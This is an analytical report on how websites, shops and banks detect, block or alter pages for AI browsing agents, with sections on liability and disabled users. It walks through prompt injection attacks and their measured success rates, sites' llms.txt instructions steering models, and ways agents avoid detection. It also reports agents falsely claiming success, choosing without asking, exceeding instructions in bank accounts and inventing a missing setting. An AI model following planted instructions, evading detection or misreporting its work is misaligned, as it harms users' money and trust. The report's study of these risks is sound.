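The researchers counted as a refusal any error message, test to prove the visitor is human, block notice, or 25 seconds without an answer. The low figure for Firefox shows that sites weren't reacting to just any change of name. The refusals of AI names weren't temporary faults either, since 98.6 percent of them recurred when the researchers tried again four or five days later.

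Refusal rates varied by type of site. Online shops refused fetchers 29 percent of the time and travel sites 37 percent, though the study included only 83 travel sites. Software and documentation sites refused them about 12 percent of the time. In a separate sample of less popular sites, the sites refused each fetcher between 8 and 11 percent of the time.

### Real fetchers and impostors

None of these requests came from the IP addresses that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish, so any site that checked would have seen that they were fake. More than a fifth of the sites refused requests that used the name of Googlebot, Google's crawler. Few sites want to disappear from Google's results, so this suggests that many do check.

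Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by asking Anthropic's real fetcher, through Claude, to open 326 pages. Sites had refused to serve 180 of these pages to the researchers' copy of the fetcher. The real fetcher received 77 percent of those 180 pages, and sites blocked it on only 2 percent. On another 14 percent, the fetcher itself stopped because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out.

A fifth of popular sites refuse a program that claims without proof to be ChatGPT's fetcher, but this does not show that they refuse the real one. Many sites can evidently tell Anthropic's fetcher from an impostor, probably by its network address. The study did not test any other company's real fetcher.

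The researchers also compared the same program under an AI name and under Chrome's. When it gave Chrome's name, 61 to 69 percent of the refusals disappeared, depending on the network. Most of the remaining refusals presumably came from sites that reject any program that isn't a full browser. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that agents built on open frameworks lose substantial access when they identify themselves honestly.

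That conclusion seems too strong. An honest agent from a small company would give its own name, not ChatGPT-User. The closest comparison in the study is the unknown research bot, which only 5.7 percent of sites refused. Sites may therefore refuse an honest newcomer less often than an impostor using a famous name, at least until the newcomer is well known enough for them to write rules about it. But sites refused Chrome's name even less often, so agents have some incentive not to declare themselves.

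The study covers public pages during one week of October 2026. The researchers never logged in, and they left out carts and search pages. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about agents that read kettle reviews, but very little about agents that buy a kettle or log in to a bank account to pay an electricity bill.

### Refusals that no policy mentions

Two intermediaries, Cloudflare and Akamai, carry out most of the refusals. They serve 49 percent of the sites, but those sites account for 75 percent of the refusals. Of the sites behind Akamai, 32 percent refused the unknown bot and 45 percent refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests a general distrust of automation. Of the sites behind Cloudflare, 0.9 percent refused the unknown bot and 27 percent refused ChatGPT-User, so the rules there seem to target known AI names.

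Some sites distinguish agents with a waiting user from bots without one. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one of eight AI bot names, 350 refused only training crawlers and let in the fetchers that act for users. But 726 refused all eight, and Chen and colleagues think these sites made a single decision about everything called AI. Among the less popular sites behind Cloudflare, 25 percent refused GPTBot, a training crawler, and only 9 percent refused ChatGPT-User, a fetcher, apparently because of a default setting aimed at training. An intermediary's default can therefore keep users' agents from being refused at sites whose owners have never thought about them.

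Users can't find out about most of these refusals in advance. About 88 percent of the refusals of fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt doesn't disallow those fetchers. Also, 62 percent of the sites that do disallow a fetcher still served it the page.

Some of this is less inconsistent than it looks, because a site can sensibly allow ChatGPT's real fetcher in robots.txt while blocking an impostor. However, most of the refusals gave only a "403 Forbidden" code. An agent that receives one can tell its user that the site refused it, but not whether the site objects to all agents, to AI companies or only to visitors it can't verify.

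### Agents that don't identify themselves

Addresses and signatures help only with agents that identify themselves. Wang and colleagues list four agents that don't sign their requests: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. Even agents that sign their requests can identify themselves inconsistently. The AI Agent Index found that ChatGPT Agent, which does sign, uses names that resemble Chrome's.

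Wang and colleagues tested how well a service could recognise such agents without their help. They studied those four agents as well as ChatGPT Agent, Claude's Chrome extension and Manus. Each agent made about 1,000 visits to their test website, and the 56 students made 546 in total. The researchers trained a classifier called FP-Agent on four-fifths of the visits and kept the rest to test it. FP-Agent sorts visitors into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people.

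The classifier could use browser fingerprints, behaviour or both. Pointer movement was especially revealing because agents registered none between clicks, while the students moved their pointers continuously. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a class's visits that the classifier identifies with the share of its identifications of that class that are correct.

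| Evidence used | Score on tasks from its training | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks, such as booking a flight and shopping, and tested it on the third. The classifier became much less reliable when it used behaviour alone, probably because it had learned how each agent fills in particular forms. A real shop would have to train the classifier on its own pages.

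The near-perfect scores from combining both kinds of evidence may also overstate the classifier's accuracy. The students used their own computers, while the local agents ran on a few machines belonging to the researchers, so the classifier could partly have learned to recognise those machines. Fingerprints would help much less in detecting an agent that runs in the customer's own Chrome browser.

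The classifier has to put every visitor into one of its eight classes, so it would label a new agent as a known agent or a person until somebody collected examples and retrained it. Wang and colleagues think the general difference between agents and people may carry over to new agents, but they didn't test this. A determined operator can often avoid detection.

Accuracy levelled off after about one minute with both kinds of evidence, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. The agents usually finished their tasks within three minutes, so a shop that relied on behaviour might identify an agent only after it had placed its order.

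Wang and colleagues also switched on the AI-blocking tools in Cloudflare's free plan. The tools fully blocked only Manus, which identifies itself, while the other six agents completed their tasks. A small shop that assumes its settings keep agents out may therefore be wrong. The test is weaker evidence about the paid products that banks and large retailers use, and some of the free tools were built for crawlers.

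Even perfect detection wouldn't show whether a customer had sent the agent. A customer who needs a kettle can install Skyvern, and so can a reseller who wants every discounted kettle in the shop. Cloudflare similarly complains that sites can see an agent but never the person behind it, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). Its remedy is a "Hashed User ID", a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent, for example by blocking an abusive user without shutting out the rest. The code works only if the agent's maker takes part, so it doesn't help with agents that hide.

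### How many flagged visitors are people?

A detector that seems accurate can still be wrong about many of the visitors it flags, because people far outnumber agents. Suppose a shop has a million visits, 2 percent from agents and the rest from people. A detector that catches 95 percent of agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of people would flag 19,000 visits from agents and 9,800 from people, so about a third of the flagged visits would be from people.

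The detector catches 19,000 of the 20,000 agents. It also flags 9,800 of the 980,000 visits by people. Of the 28,800 flagged visits, 34 percent are therefore by people. In general, if *a* is the share of visits that agents make, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flagged visits that people make is

(1 − *a*)*f* / [(1 − *a*)*f* + *ad*]

The result depends heavily on how common agents are and how often the detector raises a false alarm. In all the rows below, the detector is assumed to catch 95 percent of agents.

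| Visits by agents | False alarm rate | Agents flagged | People flagged | People as a share of flagged visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 19,000 | 980 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |
| 10% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |

FP-Agent's perfect score doesn't establish what false alarm rate a shop should expect. A fifth of the 546 student visits is about 109, and a detector that makes no mistakes in that many visits could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 2.7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, the shop would flag 26,460 people and 19,000 agents. The real uncertainty is larger, because the visits came from just 56 undergraduates, and customers who use a screen reader may behave quite differently.

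The shop's response to flagged visitors therefore matters as much as the detector. Suppose 3 percent of the 9,800 wrongly flagged people would each have bought a $60 kettle. If the shop refuses everyone it flags, it loses 294 orders worth $17,640. If it asks flagged visitors to confirm their order on a phone, only those 294 people see an unnecessary prompt. If each prompt takes 25 cents' worth of time, they lose $73.50 worth in total. So a shop can reasonably ask for confirmation based on an uncertain detector, but it needs much better evidence before refusing someone.

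### The agents that Walmart stopped by accident

Bot defences can also stop agents that a shop wants to admit. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting from 6 October, reports that human-verification prompts inadvertently blocked agents even on partner sites such as Walmart's. Muse was presumably among the blocked agents, since Walmart is one of Meta's partners.

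Fraud defences are likely to treat Muse as suspicious. It runs in Meta's cloud and, as PPC Land reported, pays with a card generated for each transaction. A shop would therefore get an order from an unfamiliar computer with a card number it has no record of, just as it would if a thief were testing stolen cards. A commercial agreement between Meta and Walmart doesn't solve this unless somebody gives the fraud filter a reliable way to recognise Muse.

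These failures can come late in a task. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) describes sites ejecting agents at the last moment, when the user may have assumed the purchase was going through. People who shop without agents may be affected too. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, expects more sites to ask visitors to prove they aren't robots.

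Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced a separate channel for agents, the "Agent Gateway", on 21 October, along with profiles for agents and new terms. Customers can require approval for every purchase or set a spending limit, and Walmart keeps the agent's purchases separate from the customer's own orders, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* reported that by 23 November, Muse had become the first agent able to buy this way.

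With such a profile, Walmart doesn't have to infer from typing or fonts that a customer sent Muse, because the customer has set the agent up. This doesn't help customers whose agents Walmart hasn't connected. ClawBeat reports that Meta, Walmart, the payments company Stripe and others are also developing an open standard for agents' dealings with businesses. The standard might eventually extend the same treatment to smaller agents.

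### Pages altered for agents

An agent can detect when a site refuses to send it a page. If the site sends a different page instead, the agent and its user may not notice. Chen and colleagues found that between 3.2 and 4.6 percent of sites sent different pages to bots with AI names. But 2.9 percent did the same to the unknown bot, so most of the differences were unrelated to AI. Many were shorter or differently built pages sent to anything that isn't a browser.

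Even fewer sites served text written for AI systems and withheld it from browsers. The researchers confirmed four by hand. Two served documentation for coding agents, and a third served an introduction to its documentation written for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy in the page it returned to every request made under an AI name, but left it out for browsers and Googlebot. The researchers link this to a published report about *TIME* magazine.

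A reader of the magazine can recognize an advertisement, but if an agent works the bank's claims into its answer, the user may take them for the magazine's reporting. An advertisement isn't necessarily deceptive, though, and a publisher that loses human readers to AI answers still has to earn money.

Chen and colleagues had six AI models answer questions from both versions of a page, and another model judged whether the user would come away with materially different information. Answers differed 61 to 78 percentage points more often when text had been removed than between two ordinary visits to the same page, and 31 to 60 points more often when text had been replaced. When the site refused to serve the page, nearly every answer changed, though some may have correctly reported that the site had blocked the model.

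Sites also try to influence agents openly. About 17 percent of the domains that returned a page had a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for AI models. On about 70 sites, this file included instructions for models on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer to other sources, or which of its products to recommend. The models' answers agreed with such an instruction 57 percent of the time when the researchers left it in and 50 percent when they removed it. Telling the models to distrust retrieved text didn't remove the effect.

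These results are somewhat reassuring about deliberate deception on public pages, but they leave shopping largely unexamined. The researchers compared text, so their method could miss a change to a picture or a price. They also couldn't see pages reserved for verified agents, except through the one fetcher they tested, and a shop that wanted to show agents different offers would probably do so on those pages.

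Walmart's arrangement with Muse is somewhat like this, though Walmart hasn't hidden that agents use a separate entrance. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. Suppose Walmart sells 40 kettles and gives Muse a list of eight. Muse may pick the best of the eight and still miss a better one. A customer who approves the order sees the chosen kettle and its price, but not the 32 left off the list.

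### What the user needs to know

A bare error code helps the user little more than a secret refusal. The service should say whether it doesn't admit agents, couldn't verify this one, or has received too many requests from it. In the first case the user can do the task by hand or go elsewhere, in the second the agent's maker has something to fix, and in the third the user can wait.

The message should also include a link that opens the same page for the user, with the cart intact. That would help people the detector flags by mistake, and would have helped Walmart's customers before the company built its gateway.

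A plain-text version of a product page may serve an agent better than one full of menus and pictures, so not every altered page wrongs the user. But the price, stock, delivery terms and range of products should be the same on both versions, unless the service openly tells the customer about the difference. Advertisements should carry a label that the agent can pass on. If a shop gives agents a shortened list, it should say how many products it left out and whether sellers can pay to be included.

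Users also need a way to check whether a site shows their agent a different page from the one it shows people. Chen and colleagues suggest that companies whose AI answers questions using web pages should fetch each page a second time as an ordinary browser, and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This would break Amazon's rule that an agent must identify itself in every request. A shop could remove the conflict by publishing the agents' version of each page at an address that anyone can open. It could also link to the ordinary product page from the screen where the customer approves the order, so that someone about to pay $66 for a kettle could see that people who shop by hand pay $60.

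## Whether agents are safe enough for bank accounts

A user whose agent pays $66 for a $60 kettle loses six dollars. If the agent sends a $400 electricity payment to the wrong company, the user may lose all of it, and an agent that has logged in with the user's password could do much more damage. In the autumn of 2026, several of the largest American financial companies decided not to accept that risk.

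### What the banks and card issuers refuse

On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank wouldn't let "just any outside agent" in because the risk to its clients and itself was too great (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). On the same call, the finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said that JPMorgan blocks some services that let agents move money with a customer's shared login, an approach he called insecure (EconoTimes, 2026, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*).

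JPMorgan says it supports customer-authorised data sharing through open banking providers. Meta's Muse already reads users' balances and transactions through one such provider, Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts. Muse could therefore tell a user that the electricity bill is due and that the account has enough money to cover it, but the user would still have to make the payment. JPMorgan says it is working on a safer way to give agents access.

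JPMorgan also stops agents from shopping with its credit cards when the customer has given the agent the card number, as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported on 13 November. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

Charles Schwab, a stockbroker, blocks agents that try to log in as a client. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on 28 October that Schwab might see a particular agent try 30, 40 or 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). That is very few for a firm with millions of accounts. Wurster concludes that clients have little interest in giving agents their logins, but the figure includes only agents Schwab recognised.

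American Express allows agents to shop for its cardholders through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November. The agent looks for products and prepares the order, then the cardholder checks the final cart and confirms the purchase, according to Apetrei (2026), *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*. The table compares this with what some other financial companies allow.

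| Company | Approved route | What an agent can do through it |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Open banking providers | Read account data |
| Charles Schwab | A connection that Schwab controls, now in a limited trial | Trade, but not move money |
| Scalable Capital (Germany) | Connections to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | Place trades that the user approves, but not make payments or withdrawals |
| American Express | ChatGPT Wallet | Buy things, once the user confirms each purchase |
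| Robinhood | Connections to outside agents | Trade shares and make card purchases without approval of each one |

Schwab and Robinhood are both stockbrokers, and their customers can choose from much the same AI models, so the models' error rates alone can't explain why the two companies' policies differ. Part of the difference must come from how much loss each company will tolerate and who it expects to pay for it.

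### Prompt injection

Someone could plant text in a web page or email that leads a user's agent to pay a stranger $400. Several laboratories have measured how often such attacks work on their agents, though none of the tests below used a real bank account.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) described 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack on its browser extension. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without special defences and 11.2 percent with them. By November 2025 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better defences, and an automated attacker that adjusted its approach and had 100 tries at each scenario succeeded about 1 percent of the time. Anthropic wrote that even this rate was a meaningful risk.

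The next model did worse on a different test. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's published account of how it tested the model, covered an agent that operates a whole computer by looking at the screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. When the attacker could try 200 times, at least one attempt succeeded in 78.6 percent of the scenarios, or 57.1 percent with safeguards on. If each try had an independent 17.8 percent chance, 200 tries would almost always have succeeded, so the agent must have resisted some of the attacks reliably. But a criminal can send the same email to a million people and needs only some of the attacks to work.

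WASP (Evtimov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by researchers at Meta, tested agents on copies of two real websites where an attacker could only post content as an ordinary user might. The agents began to follow the attacker's instructions between 16 and 86 percent of the time, depending on the model and setup, but finished what the attacker wanted at most 17 percent of the time. They often failed because they weren't capable enough, a protection that disappears as agents improve.

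Anthropic has since replaced all of these models, and its current ones may resist attacks much better. Attackers have better models now too.

A success rate also applies only to agents that encounter an attack. Suppose a bank's customers run 10 million agent sessions a month, and one in 10,000 involves planted text that asks for a payment. That makes 1,000 attacks. If 1 percent succeed and each takes $400, customers lose $4,000 in total. If 17.8 percent succeed, they lose $71,200, or $1.78 million if each successful attack takes $10,000. The bank can control how much a hijacked agent is able to send, but it can't control how often attacks occur, or even estimate that well, because nobody has published their real frequency.

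### Mistakes, stolen logins and impostors

An agent can also pay the wrong company without anybody attacking it. OpenAI's system card for Operator, the browsing agent it released in January 2025, described a trial in which an early version made 13 mistakes on 100 ordinary tasks. Five were hard to undo or potentially serious, such as sending an email to the wrong person. OpenAI then added confirmation requests, which prevented most such mistakes. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the trial is weak evidence of how often one would misdirect a payment today.

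Evidence from real bank accounts is thinner. On 22 October, Axios reported that major American banks had found outside agents working in customers' accounts, and that some appeared to have exceeded their instructions. EconoTimes said Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. On 16 November, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that major banks reported agents trying to act inside retail accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) notes that the speech gave no count. Agents evidently get into accounts, but these reports can't show how often they do harm.

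Stolen logins are a separate danger, because a company that stores bank passwords for millions of users is an attractive target even if its agent never makes a mistake. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note about criminals who allegedly used three open-source agents to break into at least 27 organisations, and who took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Judging by the article, the victims weren't makers of personal agents. The case mainly shows that thieves still want stored payment details and can now automate the search for them. Scoped tokens would limit the damage from such a theft.

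Finally, a fraudster might pretend to be a customer's agent. Axios reported that some agents had telephoned banks' call centres, where clerks have no good way to check whether the customer sent the software. Legitimate agents also set off many of the usual fraud checks, but if a bank relaxes those checks for any visitor that claims to be an agent, thieves can make the same claim. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference in June said banks hadn't built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer.

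### Who pays when $400 goes to the wrong company

Suppose an agent is meant to pay the user's electricity company but sends $400 to another company with a similar name. Who loses the money depends on how the agent paid and why the payment went wrong.

In the United States, Regulation E limits how much customers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. A customer who reports a stolen password within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 after that, and customers who ignore their statements for more than 60 days can lose more.

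But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it. Under the official commentary on the regulation, this holds even if that person exceeds the customer's instructions. Someone who lends a bank card to a cousin to withdraw $50 has no claim if the cousin withdraws $400, unless they had already told the bank that the cousin could no longer use the account. A user who gave an agent a password would therefore probably bear the whole loss if the agent exceeded its instructions. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes a shared password as a transfer of liability for this reason.

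The fact that an agent isn't a person doesn't seem to help the user. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Perplexity's shopping assistant, then the user made the transfer. If the company behind the agent made the transfer, the user had given that company the login.

Prompt injection is a harder case. The attacker never had the customer's permission or password. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said that a transfer is unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a login and then uses it, and a user could argue that hijacking an agent is much the same. The bank could answer that the user gave account access to the agent that made the payment. Regulation E doesn't clearly settle this, so users should assume they may lose the dispute.

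In November, Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers that they are responsible for what outside agents do with their accounts, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Under Citi's terms, customers are also responsible for losses after hackers break into the agent. Customers don't take on this added liability when they use Citi's own agents.

For an agent's ordinary mistakes, such terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already implies. They seem to go too far when hackers steal a password from the agent's maker and use it themselves. The customer never gave those hackers the login, a contract can't waive the protections of the law behind Regulation E, and under the official commentary a customer's carelessness can't increase their liability. Such a customer should dispute the loss whatever the bank's terms say.

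European customers are better off in some of these cases. Under the EU's payment rules, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but can leave the customer to cover up to €50. Customers lose this protection if they commit fraud or are grossly negligent, and a bank might well argue that sharing a password is grossly negligent. But if the bank didn't ask for strong authentication, the customer pays nothing unless they committed fraud.

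If a user approves a €400 payment on a screen that shows the wrong company's name, the payment is authorised and the user probably bears the loss. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to warn customers when a payee's name doesn't match the account number. This helps when the number is wrong, but not when an agent has chosen the wrong company and entered its details correctly. If a licensed payment company makes an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from that company if it was at fault.

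A user who paid by credit card may be able to get a chargeback, in which the card issuer takes the money back through the merchant's bank. If the electricity company was fake, the user could argue that they received nothing for their $400. The claim is weaker if a real company credited the payment to a stranger's account, and the user would do better to ask that company for a refund. American law also limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but a purchase by an agent that had permission to use the card may not count as unauthorised.

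| What went wrong | US bank transfer | EU bank transfer | US credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong company | User probably loses $400 | User probably loses €400 if they approved it | User can dispute it if they received nothing |
| Planted text redirected the payment | Unsettled | Depends on whether the user approved it | User can probably dispute it |
| A thief used a stolen login or card, or posed as the agent | User loses up to $50 if they report it promptly | User loses up to €50, unless grossly negligent | User loses up to $50 |

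In every case, somebody has to establish what the user told the agent to do. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A signed mandate would help, but an agent that logs in with a password doesn't supply one.

### The earlier fight over screen scraping

Agent makers and consumer advocates can reply that refusing agents without offering an alternative makes customers less safe. People who want their bills paid will give their password to a less careful agent, or use one in their own browser that the bank can't recognise. Banks made the same case against shared passwords when budgeting apps used them to log in to customers' accounts.

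From around 2000, companies called data aggregators collected people's bank data by screen scraping. The customer gave the aggregator a username and password, and its software logged in as the customer and copied the balances and transactions from the page. In late 2015 several large banks, including JPMorgan, interrupted this access for a time, citing security and the load on their servers. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned in his April 2016 letter to shareholders that if a rogue employee of an aggregator used a customer's password to steal money, the customer would bear the loss. In October 2016 Richard Cordray, then head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said he was gravely concerned by reports of banks limiting access instead of making it safe.

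The two sides gradually settled on APIs. In January 2017, JPMorgan agreed to supply data this way to Intuit, which then owned the budgeting app Mint, and in 2018 it reached an agreement with Plaid. The customer now logs in on the bank's page and chooses which accounts to share, and the app gets a scoped token instead of the password. By 2020, JPMorgan was ready to announce that it would turn away apps that still used passwords.

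The banks were right that shared passwords were dangerous, but customers did need some way to share their data, as the aggregators said. JPMorgan's final ban on shared passwords was easier to defend than its interruptions of the apps' access in 2015, because by then the apps had another way to get the data. Agents that only read accounts have a similar alternative today, but agents that pay bills still have none at JPMorgan.

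APIs didn't end the dispute over who pays for access to bank data. JPMorgan found in 2025 that only 13 percent of data requests came from customers making transactions, and its dispute with Plaid ended with Plaid agreeing to pay for access, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). An agent that checks a balance every hour would add to the traffic JPMorgan complained about, because those requests don't come from a customer making a transaction.

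Most aggregators only read data, which limits the comparison with agents. A budgeting app that misread a page showed the wrong balance, but an agent that makes the same mistake can send $400 to a stranger. The history of aggregators is therefore good evidence that agents can read accounts safely, but weaker evidence that they can make payments safely.

Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy with Sierra, a customer service company, that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. Beliūnas writes that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design Meta's official route. If so, those banks may regard their blocks as temporary.

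### Which restrictions the risks justify

Banks have a strong case for blocking agents that log in with a customer's password, especially in the United States, where customers lose much of their legal protection by sharing it. But they should offer agents another way to access accounts, or some customers will hide their agents better.

Read-only access is a sensible place for a bank to start because it prevents an agent from sending money. It doesn't protect privacy, because a hijacked agent can still leak what it reads. The bank should also hide full account numbers, since in the United States anyone with an account number and the bank's routing number can try to collect money from the account. Schwab's rule leaves a similar gap, because an agent that can trade but not withdraw can still lose a client's savings by buying the wrong shares.

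A list of approved payees does more to prevent theft than a spending limit. If the agent can pay only companies that the customer has approved, text planted by an attacker can't send money to a criminal's account, even if the agent follows it. The customer would have to add new payees personally, on a device that the agent doesn't control. The agent could still pay the wrong amount or pay twice, so the bank also needs a monthly limit. If the limit for the electricity company is $450, the worst result is a $450 payment to a company that can credit the customer's next bill.

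Barr warned that agents watching interest rates and signs of trouble could move many customers' deposits at once, and that a bank run could then develop within minutes. These rules would also reduce that risk. It is a reason to slow down large transfers, but gives little reason to stop an agent from paying an electricity bill. Barr himself called for checks on the customer's consent to specific actions.

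Total refusal is easiest to justify for actions that could empty a customer's account, such as making large transfers to new recipients or changing the phone number that receives security codes. It is also reasonable for a bank that can't yet enforce narrower limits. The evidence doesn't support permanently refusing small payments to known companies.

A bank could cheaply test whether agents are safe enough by letting a few thousand customers use them to pay their regular bills and covering any losses itself. If agents made 10,000 such payments without an error, the bank could be about 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 0.03 percent. The average loss on a $400 bill would then be below 12 cents.

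## What blocking agents means for disabled users

When a bank blocks their agent, most customers can log in and pay the $400 electricity bill themselves, but a blind customer may not be able to. Blind people usually use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. On a badly built payment form, the screen reader may announce every control only as "button". If the bank also blocks the agent, the customer may have to give a relative their password. Bot defences have shut out disabled customers in this way for more than twenty years.

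### Tests that only some people can pass

CAPTCHAs amount to a denial of service for many disabled people, according to *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body. A screen reader can't read distorted letters in a picture, and a site can't describe them in text without giving bots the answer. Many sites offer a recording of words or digits over background noise instead. Blind users often have to replay it several times, sometimes while their screen reader talks over it. Deaf-blind people can use neither version. Distorted letters are also hard for people with dyslexia, and sums for people with dyscalculia. Sliders and small games can shut out anyone who can't use a mouse or touchscreen.

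Studies of how often disabled people fail these tests are small. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021), a survey of the field, cites one in which six blind people completed 46 percent of the audio tasks in reCAPTCHA, the most widely used system. If each attempt were independent, about one person in six would still be locked out after three tries. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which proposes a replacement based on thermal images, also tested reCAPTCHA on people with poor eyesight, who got 71 percent of attempts right with their glasses and 48 percent without. They could see well enough to attempt the pictures, so blind people would probably do worse.

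Audio tests are slow even for the general public. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) cites an earlier large study in which people took 28.4 seconds on average to solve an audio test and 9.8 seconds to read distorted text.

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) have long allowed CAPTCHAs if the site describes their purpose in text and offers a version for another sense. WCAG 2.2, published in October 2023, added a rule on accessible authentication. At the middle of its three levels, the one laws usually adopt, a site may not require users to remember a password or solve a puzzle to log in unless it offers another method or lets a tool help. A site complies if it lets a password manager fill in the password. But the rule still permits tests that ask users to recognise objects, such as buses, and it covers only login, so a shop could put a puzzle at the checkout.

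This rule allows software to do part of the login for the user. A vault that fills in a password while an agent is working seems to fit the rule's purpose, though W3C presumably had ordinary password managers in mind.

Disabled users can't depend on an agent to get past a CAPTCHA. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of one of Anthropic's most powerful models trying to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. The model reconsidered its answer for so long that the test expired. Even an agent that could solve the puzzle may not be allowed to, because Amazon's terms forbid agents to solve CAPTCHAs. When OpenAI's cloud browser gets stuck, it asks the user to take over, which leaves a blind user with a puzzle they can't see.

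### What blind users have achieved with agents

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people a browsing agent for a week. The participants made 576 requests that the agent could in principle have carried out, across 40 sites and online programs, including shops, travel sites and calendars.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task correctly | 189 |
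| It made a mistake but reported success | 113 |
| The request left out details, and the agent went ahead without asking | 107 |
| Several options fitted, and the agent picked one without asking | 75 |
| It did not finish | 92 |

The agent reported success 484 times but was right only 189 times, or 39 percent. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several flavours at the same price without mentioning the rest. Interviews showed that in 95 percent of such cases, participants hadn't realised they had a choice. A sighted user would probably have noticed the other bottles on the screen.

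Yet the same people did better with this unreliable agent than with a screen reader alone, which was their realistic alternative. When they compared the two methods on six tasks each, they completed 40 percent with the agent and 25 percent with the screen reader. The agent took 42 seconds per task and the screen reader took 217.

Peng and colleagues then built an agent, Morae, that pauses and describes the options when a request is ambiguous. Ten other blind or low-vision people tried it on nine tasks. They completed 5.5 on average with Morae, 3.9 with OpenAI's Operator and 2.6 with the original type of agent. Morae took 129 seconds to Operator's 87, mainly because it paused for the user's input.

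Participants found Operator's work hard to check because it ran on a remote computer and showed them pictures of the page, which their screen readers couldn't read. Signing requests works best for cloud agents like Operator, so a service that admits only agents that sign might shut out the local agents that blind customers can check more easily.

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) followed eight blind people for three weeks as they gave an agent 1,258 commands in desktop programs such as Word and Excel. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5 percent of them. It sometimes invented controls, and once it wrongly reported that Word had no setting for custom margins. A blind user can't glance at the menu to catch that error. Some participants kept the agent away from banking and passwords, so the study doesn't show how well it would have paid a bill.

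The makers of these models have since released much more capable ones, and the same people would probably succeed more often today. Other studies also found benefits, but they don't establish how much agents help. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) observed a single low-vision technology expert, who needed less effort to browse with Perplexity's Comet but had limited control over it. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 blind or low-vision people did better with a research prototype of a conversational browsing system than with screen readers.

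SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) relays two accounts from a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. One person asked an AI tool how to use a tube of skin medicine and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another had an AI tool read inaccessible tax forms and received information that would have caused serious filing mistakes. Both avoided harm, the second by checking with another person. These tools only gave information, but an agent that misread an electricity bill could then pay it.

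Nearly all of this evidence concerns blind and low-vision people. Someone who can see the screen but has trouble moving a pointer might benefit more from an agent, since they could see at a glance what it had put in the cart.

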